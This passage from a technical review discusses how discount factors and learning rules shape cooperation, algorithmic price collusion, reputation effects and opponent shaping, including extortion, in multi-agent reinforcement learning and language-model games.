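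The number of available prices also mattered. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised it from 15 to 200 without extending training, the average price fell from 64% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 23%. They explain that the same amount of exploration then has to cover many more states. Calvano and colleagues, who trained until the policies stopped changing, still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

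### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where learning software for setting petrol prices spread after 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied this market in a 2024 paper. As Bertrand and colleagues summarize it, adopting the software raised a station's profit margin only when several competitors used it. Asker and colleagues cite increases of up to 38% and note that the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software.

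The pattern suggests that the programs affect each other, and that stations did not simply get better at judging what customers would pay. But it fits both explanations, because a threat works only against a rival that reacts, and spontaneous coupling happens only when the rival is also learning. Against a rival with a fixed policy, a Q-learner with enough exploration would learn its best response, whatever its γ.

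Researchers also can't tell from the data how the software discounts future profits. They see the prices that stations charged, but not how the programs would have responded to a price cut that never happened. They can't rerun the market with γ set to 0. Calvano and colleagues write that field studies of this kind typically can't identify the mechanism behind high prices.

It isn't clear how closely the software in use resembles these Q-learners. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms learn by themselves. But it notes that Q-learning is too slow for a live market. At one price change every five minutes, 850,000 periods would take eight years. Other methods may be faster. Calvano and colleagues report that a study by Kevin Frick found that actor–critic sellers learned to punish price cuts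 much sooner than Q-learners.

Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first, but what a seller learns with one partner hardly carries over to another. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different runs without further learning, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. In the 2020 experiment, where the new pairs kept learning, their profit gain first dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

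Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand copies of pricing programs and test them in a simulated market. An authority that could also retrain the programs could run both tests, by setting γ to 0 and by calculating how much a seller could gain against its rival.

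## Groups of learners sharing a resource or a network

When one of two sellers cuts its price, the other can punish it directly. In a larger group, a member who stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts everyone else. A group's actions can also change the conditions that all its members face later, for example when fishing boats catch all the fish in a lake.

Suppose four farms share an irrigation canal. Each year, each farm either spends 1 on work on the canal or shirks. One farm's work produces benefits worth 2, which all four farms share equally, so a farm gets back only 0.5 of the 1 it spends.

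| Other farms that work | Reward for working | Reward for shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Shirking always earns a farm 0.5 more than working, but each farm gets 1 if all work and 0 if all shirk. This is a public goods game. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which all contributions are multiplied by a factor r and the total is divided equally among n players. If r lies between 1 and n, each player earns the most by contributing nothing, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes.

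If one farm shirks and another retaliates by shirking the next year, the first loses 0.5, but so do the two farms that did nothing wrong. With 50 farms, one farm's work brings each of them only 0.04. Shirking for a year then gains 0.96, and at least 24 other farms must shirk for a year to cancel that gain. Mistakes are also more common in large groups. If each farm accidentally fails to work in 1% of years, at least one fails in about 4% of years with four farms and in almost 40% with 50. A rule that everyone stops working after any failure would soon end all work in the larger group.

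The example becomes a stochastic game if the canal can collapse. A stochastic game has several states, and the agents' combined actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. With one agent it is a Markov decision process, and with one state it is a repeated game. Each farm that shirks adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the canal collapses before the next year. While the canal is out of use, every farm loses 5 a year whatever it does, and the canal has a 10% chance of reopening each year.

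### When patience removes the dilemma

Suppose the other three farms always work. If the fourth shirks for one year, it gains 0.5 and adds 5 percentage points to the risk of collapse. A collapse costs it 6 a year, since it loses 5 instead of earning 1, and each further year of damage follows with probability 0.9. Counted from the first year of the collapse, the discounted cost is 6/(1−0.9γ). The farm should therefore work if

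0.05 × γ × 6/(1−0.9γ) > 0.5

which means that γ must be above 2/3. If other farms shirk, the canal is worth less and will probably collapse soon anyway, so one farm's work protects less and the threshold rises.

| Other farms that always shirk | Working is best if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.83 |

Below 0.67, a farm does best to shirk, whatever fixed policies the others follow. Between 0.67 and 0.83, its best choice depends on those policies, as in the stag hunt. Above 0.83, working is best whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma. The risk of collapse deters shirking, so no farm has to remember who shirked or punish anyone for it.

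In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) analysed a game of this kind with climate change in mind. The "tragedy" is the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource, and the "comedy" is the case in which cooperation is best for each actor. According to a talk by Barfuss, *On Caring for the Future under Risk of Collapse*, their main result holds only if the collapse is severe enough and far enough away in time.

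The canal example illustrates both conditions. If a collapse only reduced each farm's yearly reward from 1 to 0, no γ below 1 would make working worthwhile. Patience matters more when the collapse is further off. If each shirking farm added 25 percentage points to the risk, a farm whose neighbours all work should work too at any γ above 0.26, so even impatient farms would look after the canal. If each added only 1 point, γ would have to be above 0.98.

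Barfuss and colleagues also found that in large groups, the critical impact of a collapse converges to a fixed value per actor that doesn't depend on r, the factor researchers usually regard as the source of the dilemma. The same is true of the canal. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the risk when everyone shirks stays at 20%, however many farms there are. With 100 farms, each must lose about 102 a year during a collapse for working to be worthwhile at r = 2, and about 100 at r = 3. Changing r hardly affects the necessary loss, but adding farms increases it, because each farm then controls a smaller share of the risk.

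They add that the result helps explain why polarized beliefs about human-caused climate change can threaten global agreements. In the example, a farm that doesn't believe shirking damages the canal sees no benefit in working, however patient it is.

### Averaging out the luck in learning

These thresholds show what is best for a farm, but not whether a group of learners would find it. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) reports that the researchers also studied actor–critic learners in their game. The equations for such learners come from *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019).

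An ordinary TD learner changes its policy after every step, so luck affects each change. Barfuss and colleagues instead let all the agents keep their policies fixed for a batch of steps, average the TD errors for each action, and only then update. If the batch is infinitely long, luck averages out completely and the present policies determine the next ones exactly. In each state, the probability X(a) of an action then changes according to

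X(a) ← X(a) e^(αβD(a)) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

Here D(a) is the average TD error for the action, α is the learning rate, and β controls how strongly the agent prefers the better action. For actor–critic learners, D(a) is (1−γ) times the average reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Suppose α = 0.2, β = 5, and an agent cooperates half the time. If D is 0.5 higher for defecting than for cooperating, the odds of defecting rise by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, and the probability of defecting rises from 50% to 62%. Q-learning and Sarsa have another term that moves the agent back towards trying all actions equally.

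Researchers can use the equations to map the effect of γ without running thousands of simulations. But the equations average each action's error over the times the agent took that action, so a rarely tried action is updated as fully as a common one. They therefore leave out the lag that kept Goll and colleagues' Q-learners cooperating for two million rounds.

### Taking turns in a two-state dilemma

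Barfuss and colleagues applied the equations to a game with two states. In the first state, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. In the second, these rewards are 4 and 1. In both states, a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The state changes with a probability of 10% if the players make the same move and 90% if they make different moves.

The players can do better than always cooperating. If one gives way in the first state and the other in the second, each averages 5 per step. Barfuss and colleagues point out that this makes the game a test of coordination more than of cooperation.

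Giving way costs a player 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, compared with defecting too, but makes it much more likely that the roles swap. Being the one who gets 10 is worth 10/(1+0.8γ) more than being the one who gives way, and giving way raises the chance of a swap by 80 percentage points. It therefore pays in the first state if

0.8γ × 10/(1+0.8γ) > 2

or γ > 0.31, and in the second if γ > 0.14. The actor–critic learners followed the same order. As γ rose, one player first began to give way in the second state, and at a slightly higher γ the other did so in the first.

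Whether the learners came to take turns depended on their initial probabilities of cooperating. When one player initially cooperated 51% of the time in the first state and 49% in the second, and the other did the reverse, all three kinds of learner came to take turns above a critical γ. When both players started at exactly 50% in both states, none came close to taking turns at any γ.

The symmetry of the game explains the second result. Two identical learners with identical policies always receive identical updates, so they can never take different roles. Ordinary learners would soon differ by chance, but the equations are deterministic. Symmetry can't fully explain the effect of starting behaviour, though. At γ = 0.45, actor–critic learners took turns when started from one point and always defected when started from another, and neither point was the exact 50% start.

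For a proper test of cooperation, Barfuss and colleagues used another two-state game, in which defection is the better move in each state taken alone. Sarsa learners that started out cooperating 50% of the time came to cooperate if γ was high enough, but never did when they played either state's game by itself. They could see the present state but not the previous moves, so they could not punish a defector. They had a reason to cooperate because their moves affected which state came next, as with the canal.

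### Q-learners on a network

Other researchers place hundreds or thousands of Q-learners on a grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Each learner has its own Q-table and sees only its surroundings or its own last move. Zheng and colleagues summarize such work on pairs and groups as showing that cooperation is strongest when agents have a low learning rate, so that they retain past experience, and a high γ, so that they value future rewards highly.

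Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, used plain payoffs and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Three other simulations include reputation, a score that rises when an agent cooperates and falls when it defects. In *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents in neighbourhoods with a good reputation give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs. Reputation is part of the reward in both *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In Li, Zhu and colleagues' simulation, agents with a worse reputation than their neighbours can also explore more.

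| Simulation | An agent observes | Effect of a higher γ | Effect of a lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | how many neighbours cooperate | more cooperation, almost none at 0.7 or below | more with few neighbours, less with many |
| Zhao and colleagues | how many cooperate, including itself | more cooperation | more cooperation |
| Li and colleagues | its own last move | generally more cooperation | generally more cooperation |
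| Du and colleagues | its own last move | more up to about 0.9, less near 1 | best at an intermediate rate |

Ku and colleagues attribute the lack of cooperation at γ = 0.7 to agents becoming too focused on immediate rewards, but the payoffs alone don't account for it. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.1 and a lone cooperator −0.1. With two players, cooperation can be sustained once γ reaches about 0.09 against grim trigger or 0.1 against Pavlov. At 0.7, an agent would therefore do much better to keep cooperating with a partner who punished defection.

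Cooperation is probably hard to sustain because no agent reliably punishes defection. A neighbour that sees two cooperators instead of three may not change its move, so a single defection often goes unanswered. Even in the best case, with γ = 0.9 and three neighbours, agents typically cooperated for about six rounds in a row and then defected for about fifteen. The value of 0.7 therefore describes these learners in this network and isn't a general limit on how impatient cooperators can be.

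A low learning rate preserves experience, which helps when an agent meets each situation often, but a higher rate helps it learn from few examples when situations are rare. An agent with 12 neighbours, for example, has 13 situations to learn about, from no cooperating neighbours to 12, and some of them hardly ever occur.

### What reputation changes

Reputation can remove part of the dilemma before γ matters at all. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, cooperating instead of defecting costs an agent b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1+b)/4. If the neighbours' average reputation is R, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent gives weight R to their payoff and 1−R to its own. Cooperating brings the higher immediate reward if

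R > 4b/(1+5b)

At b = 0.42, this means a reputation above 0.54. In such a neighbourhood even a myopic agent should cooperate. Li and colleagues calculate that if reputation makes up 90% of the reward, cooperating can earn more immediately, however many neighbours cooperate. A higher γ strengthens the effect, because a better reputation also raises later rewards. These results are therefore weak evidence about patience in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

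Du and colleagues found large, connected groups of cooperators at γ = 0.9 and small, fragmented ones at γ = 0.6. They found no growth at γ = 1, and suggest that expectations about the distant future hide the immediate advantage of a good reputation there.

A simpler possible explanation is that the game has no end, so at γ = 1 the estimates have no finite values to settle at. If an agent keeps repeating one action for a reward of 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for that action rises by 0.05 every round without limit. With 1% exploration, it tries the other action about once in 200 rounds, and each try closes only about a tenth of the gap between the two estimates. The gap can therefore grow to around 100, although no reward in the game is larger than 1. The agent then keeps repeating whatever pattern of moves it fell into early, good or bad. Zhao and colleagues left γ = 1 out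 of their comparison because they consider it degenerate. The fall at 1 is better read as a failure of the learning rule than as evidence that agents can be too patient to cooperate.

### How far to trust the simulations

Chance and the length of a run can decide the outcome. Zhao and colleagues found that, near the point where cooperation breaks down, identical settings led to about 80% cooperation in one run and none in another. Some populations near that point defected almost completely for about 100,000 rounds before small groups of cooperators grew and took over. Du and colleagues stopped their simulations after 100,000 rounds, as did Li and colleagues. Their models are different and may settle sooner, but a low level of cooperation after 100,000 rounds isn't necessarily final.

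The simulations also can't separate the effect of patience from that of learning speed. As with the pricing algorithms, raising γ makes each new reward a smaller part of the estimate. A lower learning rate does the same, which may be one reason the two changes so often help together. A researcher could separate the two effects by calculating each agent's best response at every γ, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for sellers, and checking whether cooperation was ever the best policy, but none of the four simulations does this.

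The broad pattern is still believable because it appears under several different rules. The exact values are less reliable. Du and colleagues, for example, give two different weights for reputation, 0.3 and 0.6, for the comparison that shows the peak at 0.9.

### Language models that read their discount factor

A language model can play such a game without being trained for it, and the designer can state the discount factor in the model's instructions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a donation game. In each round the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Donors become recipients in the next round, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay or punish a donor directly.

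The recipient can, however, send a public message about what the donor did. If agents give only to those with no reported refusal, a donor pays c now and receives b one round later, so giving is worthwhile if

γ ≥ c/b

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, for example, the threshold is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues prove that universal giving can be an equilibrium above the threshold, although universal refusal is also an equilibrium there. Without the messages, refusal is the only equilibrium at any γ.

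They told the models to maximize their own long-term reward and ran each setting five times. The table shows how often donors gave at γ = 0.99, in a game with no fixed end.

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
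| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues then varied the discount factor in the game with messages. Giving generally became more common as γ rose, most clearly in the models they class as reasoning models. In their written reasoning, these models often mentioned the discount factor and weighed what they lost by giving against the later benefit of a good reputation.

In this experiment, γ is a number in the language model's instructions, while in the others it is part of how the agent learns. A Q-learner with γ = 0.1 gives later rewards little weight in its value estimates, and it needs new experience to change them. A language model can respond to a new γ as soon as it reads it, with no change to its parameters, but it can also misjudge what the number implies or ignore it. The experiment therefore tests how well a model reasons about the incentives in its instructions, not how training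 with a low or high γ would change its behaviour.

The long future also existed only in the description. An agent that always refused ended with a score of −4, losing one point for each refusal, so each agent made just four decisions as a donor. GPT-4o Mini donated in 36% of cases even when no later partner could find out, which no value of γ would justify for an agent that cares only about its own reward.

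## Agents that take account of how others learn

In most of the cases so far with several learners, each learner treated the others as a fixed part of its environment, although they were learning too. If an agent's generosity teaches its partner to be kinder, the benefit comes only after the partner has updated its policy. An ordinary learner calculates its returns as if its partner's policy were fixed, so it gives generosity no credit for that benefit.

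*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) studied this failure in the Coin Game. A red and a blue player move around a small board on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both take every coin they can reach, each can expect to score 0. Both would do better by collecting only their own colour. Players that reacted only to the current board did not learn to do this through ordinary reinforcement learning.

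Lerer and Peysakhovich give two reasons. First, the board doesn't show who took which coins earlier, so these players can't punish a theft. Second, ordinary learning may not find a cooperative policy even when players can see enough of the past. To test this, they trained 100 pairs of policy gradient learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and let each player see both previous moves. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and 1.5 for defecting alone. With these rewards Pavlov is stable at any γ above 0.5, and every game started as if both players had just cooperated. None of the 100 pairs learned to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that a cooperative strategy is complicated and helps only if the partner has one too, while defection is simple.

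Their own solution builds in a form of tit-for-tat. Their agent learns a cooperative and a selfish policy in advance. It starts with the cooperative one and, if the partner cheats, switches to the selfish one for long enough to cancel the partner's gain. Ordinary learners paired with this agent learned to cooperate, although the agent did not have to learn reciprocity because it was built in.

### Taking the gradient through the partner's next update

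Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the learning rule instead. Let V₁ be agent 1's return and V₂ its partner's, both of which depend on the two players' policy parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent, named after the paper's title, tries to increase the return it will get after the partner's next update. If the partner is an ordinary learner with learning rate η, that update is η∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. For a small update, agent 1's new return is approximately

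V₁ + η(∇₂V₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁

Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁, and treating the last factor as a constant, gives the LOLA rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂]

The term ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary policy gradient. In the correction, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the partner's next update, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from the altered update.

A small example shows the correction at work. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore always costs a player 1 and brings the other 2. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 defects in the first round, and after that it cooperates with probability t if the partner has just cooperated and defects otherwise.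 The average discounted rewards per round are

V₁ = −2 + 2q − γtq

V₂ = −2 − q + 2γtq

With γ = 0.96 and q = t = 0.5, the slope of V₁ with respect to t is −γq = −0.48. An ordinary learner lowers t, because rewarding the partner lowers its return and seems to bring no benefit. But the partner's slope is 2γt − 1, which rises by 2γ = 1.92 per unit of t. Each unit of extra cooperation from the partner adds 2 − γt = 1.52 to V₁. The correction is therefore 1.52 × 1.92 × η, or 2.92 if η = 1, and the LOLA agent raises t. If η is below about 0.16, the correction is smaller than 0.48 and the LOLA agent lowers t too.

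The ordinary discount factor, γ, still matters because the partner learns to cooperate only if 2γt is above 1. When γ is below 0.5, this is impossible even if agent 1 repays every cooperative move. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 because cooperation requires a long horizon.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) describes training 50 pairs of agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with a memory of one round and exactly calculated gradients. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and mostly learned tit-for-tat. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

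### What LOLA assumes about the partner

A LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters, rewards and learning rule to calculate the correction. Foerster and colleagues tested agents that instead estimated the partner's parameters from its moves. In the Coin Game, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour fell to about 60% with these estimates.

Estimating another agent's parameters from its behaviour is difficult because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two neural networks different parameters that produced identical policies, and a single LOLA update made the policies very different. The way an agent stores its policy can also affect which equilibrium LOLA reaches. LOLA learns to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when policies are stored as tables of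 probabilities, but in the same game it often ended in mutual defection when they were neural networks. The paper's alternative limits how much behaviour, rather than parameters, can change in one update, and it reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably.

LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but led to heavy losses in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each went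 straight to make the other swerve.

### Joining many episodes into one

Looking one update ahead is also short-sighted. A partner may need dozens of updates to become cooperative, and Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, define a value that covers all of them:

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′)

Here x is the pair of policies, f(x) is the agent's return when the two play each other, and x′ is the pair after both have updated. This γ discounts learning updates rather than moves in the game. At γ = 0, only the present return counts, so an agent that follows the gradient of V is an ordinary learner.

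Suppose that being generous lowers an agent's return by 0.5 in each of the next ten episodes, then raises it by 1 in every later episode because the partner has learned to cooperate. Generosity is worthwhile if γ¹⁰ is above 1/3, where γ is the discount factor per episode, so γ must be above about 0.90. An agent that discounts very little between moves could still fail to be generous if its training ignores rewards from later episodes.

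M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, treats 100 episodes as one long run. Each step is a whole episode, the action is the policy chosen for that episode, and the reward is the episode's return. The partner updates its policy after each episode, and ordinary reinforcement learning over the run can learn how the partner reacts without access to its learning rule. Lu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 per move within an episode and 0.99 per episode across the run. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS observed both players' policies directly, but in the Coin Game it observed only their play.

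The table gives the average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |

With a longer horizon, the agent exploits its partner more. The earlier example shows how this is possible, since the partner learns to cooperate as long as t is above 0.52. At t = 1, the partner ends up with −1.08 per round and agent 1 with −0.96. At t = 0.55, the partner still learns to cooperate but gets −1.94, barely more than from mutual defection, while agent 1 gets −0.53. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012 and called them extortion.

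M-FOS pushed the ordinary learner's score below −2, which extortion alone can't do. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection, so that the learner was always adapting to a policy M-FOS had already dropped. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes this as a case study. The result against LOLA is less robust, because it came from training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, and when Lu and colleagues used PPO instead, both players scored about −1.03.

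Shaping can benefit both agents. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) replaced the two levels of M-FOS with a single network whose memory lasts from one episode to the next. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a grid, their agent earned 22.4 per episode and its partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two ordinary learners trained together. In the Coin Game, the agent earned 4.6 and its partner −3.4. But an agent without memory exploited its partner even more in that game, so Khan and colleagues consider it a poor test of whether an agent can shape another's learning over time.

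### Credit for changing a partner's mind

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, also join episodes, and they correct an error in how earlier methods assigned credit. A learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and updates its policy from all of them. One move therefore has a small influence on the partner's update, but the update affects every game in the batch. For a batch of B games, the credit for a move should be

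(1/B) × [later rewards in this game's present episode + rewards from all B games in later episodes]

Suppose B is 16, and a defection gains the agent 1 now but makes its partner slightly less cooperative, which reduces the agent's return from later episodes by 0.1 in each game. The total effect is 1 − 16 × 0.1 = −0.6, so the move should receive negative credit. The M-FOS rule counts the present gain in full but averages the later loss over the games, which gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This is equivalent to discounting everything after the present episode by an extra factor of 1/16. The original M-FOS experiments in the prisoner's dilemma avoided the problem because Lu and colleagues calculated the returns of each episode exactly.

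Meulemans and colleagues trained networks with long memories on runs of 20 consecutive episodes, each with ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They calculated returns across episode boundaries, and chose γ = 1 and λ = 1 after searching over a few values. With γ = 0.96 per round, a reward in the last episode would have been weighted by at most 0.0004 at the start of the run. Cutting off returns at the end of each episode would have removed the incentive to influence the partner.

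Learning-aware agents trained only with ordinary learners came to extort them. They first coaxed their partners into cooperating, then exploited them towards the end of the run. When three quarters of their partners were ordinary learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents cooperated with one another. They did not cooperate when trained with the M-FOS rule or when the group contained no ordinary learners.

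The horizon explains why ordinary learners are needed. Learning-aware agents update only after a joined run has ended, so in a group made up entirely of them, no agent sees a partner's policy change during a run. The returns then contain no information about how an agent's moves affect others' learning. Ordinary learners update during the run, which provides this information and leads the learning-aware agents to learn extortion.

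Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion turns into cooperation when two extorters meet. Suppose both cooperate with probability 0.55 after the other has cooperated and never after a defection. They soon stop cooperating, and both get close to −2. But one more cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings an expected 2 × 0.96 × 0.55 = 1.06 in return, so each has reason to cooperate more.

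They explain LOLA's success in the same way. With few look-ahead steps, a LOLA agent simulates a partner that is still close to the real one, which is also trying to extort. With 20 steps, the simulated partner has changed so much that the agent learns only to extort ordinary learners, and two such agents do badly together.

The method also worked in a small grid game with a shared river and orchard. Apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and either player can freeze the other for five steps. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods. When they trained only with ordinary learners, they left most of the cleaning to their partners, but those partners still earned more than the partners of agents trained with earlier methods.

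### Sequence models and varied partners

Joined episodes still require a designer to separate fast learners from slow ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation can arise without this separation. Its agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move based on the whole history of the game. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, drawn at random from all strategies that remember only the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

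To do well against so many strategies, an agent has to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This is in-context learning, which changes the agent's behaviour but not its parameters. Because the partner now adapts within a single game, the agent receives the reward for influencing its partner before the game ends, and an ordinary return includes that reward.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under two different algorithms, one of them a standard actor–critic method. Agents trained only against another learning agent ended up defecting, as did agents that had varied partners but were told at the start who the partner was.

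Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent against only fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response during a game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they let two extorters train against each other, and both became more cooperative, within each game and from one game to the next.

The stages support extortion as the mechanism, but the comparison with informed agents has another possible explanation. An agent that knows its partner's identity can learn separate policies for fixed partners and learners, so its policy for learners may develop as if it had never met a fixed partner. The experiments also used only small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma. Language models learn in context too, and Weis and colleagues suggest that training them with varied partners could produce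 cooperation, but they did not test this.

### Hidden gifts

All these methods rely on an agent seeing some of what its partner does. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards removed that information from a task in which an agent loses no reward by cooperating. Two agents move around a grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 once both doors are open. To earn that extra reward, the agent that uses the key first must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it and left it there.

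As in the single-agent key-and-door tasks, the reward comes long after the decisive action, but here it also depends on what the other agent has learned. If the other agent would find and use a free key only 10% of the time, the first agent gains 0.1 on average by dropping the key after opening its own door, but can lose 0.5 by dropping it too early. The other agent improves only with practice, and it gets little practice while the first agent keeps the key.

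Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms, most of them designed for teams, with ten runs each. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random, which sometimes dropped the key by accident. Several stopped dropping it altogether. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

Malenfant and Richards then added each agent's last action to its observations. Since the networks had memory, an agent could connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. Plain actor–critic agents now opened both doors far more often than random agents, although their success varied widely. Three algorithms designed for teams still failed. One of them used PPO, and Malenfant and Richards suspect that PPO's limit on how much a policy may change in one update is part of the problem.

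A correction similar to LOLA's is meant to make the successful agents more reliable. The value of dropping the key depends on the other agent's policy, which keeps changing. The correction therefore adds a second-order gradient of the shared part of the return, divided by the average logarithm of the probability that the other agent's policy gives to its final action. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses the agent's own policy instead, so it doesn't need access to the other agent, but it requires knowing which part of the reward is shared.

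After longer training, agents with and without the corrections reached fairly high success rates, but the rates varied least among those with self-correction. LOLA reached a similar typical success rate by the end but was less stable. This experiment is better evidence for self-correction than the derivation, which has to treat a fixed reward of 1 as if it changed with the agents' parameters. The main improvement came earlier, from letting agents see their own actions, so the missing information was about the agent's own past, as in Pendrith and McGarity's examples.

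Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already seen a similar failure in a larger task. Four agents shared a 30×30 grid with a different kind of berry in each quarter, and they could leave surplus berries at trees in the centre for others to find. At the end of an episode, each agent received a reward that grew exponentially with the number of kinds it had collected, minus a small penalty for every step. Over 7,000 episodes of training with a version of PPO, the agents learned to hoard. They held berries for longer and longer until about episode 3,000, and they almost stopped dropping them.

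Nguyen and colleagues see this as a failure to assign credit over time, but the incentives could also explain it. Each agent was rewarded only for the berries it collected, so leaving berries for others could help it only if they left something in return. If nobody else shares, hoarding may be the best response, however well the agent assigns credit. The agents also rarely left their own quarter, so they had little chance to discover any benefit of sharing. Placing a learner among partners that already share would help to separate these explanations. If it still hoarded when sharing earned it more reward, the problem would be how it learns.
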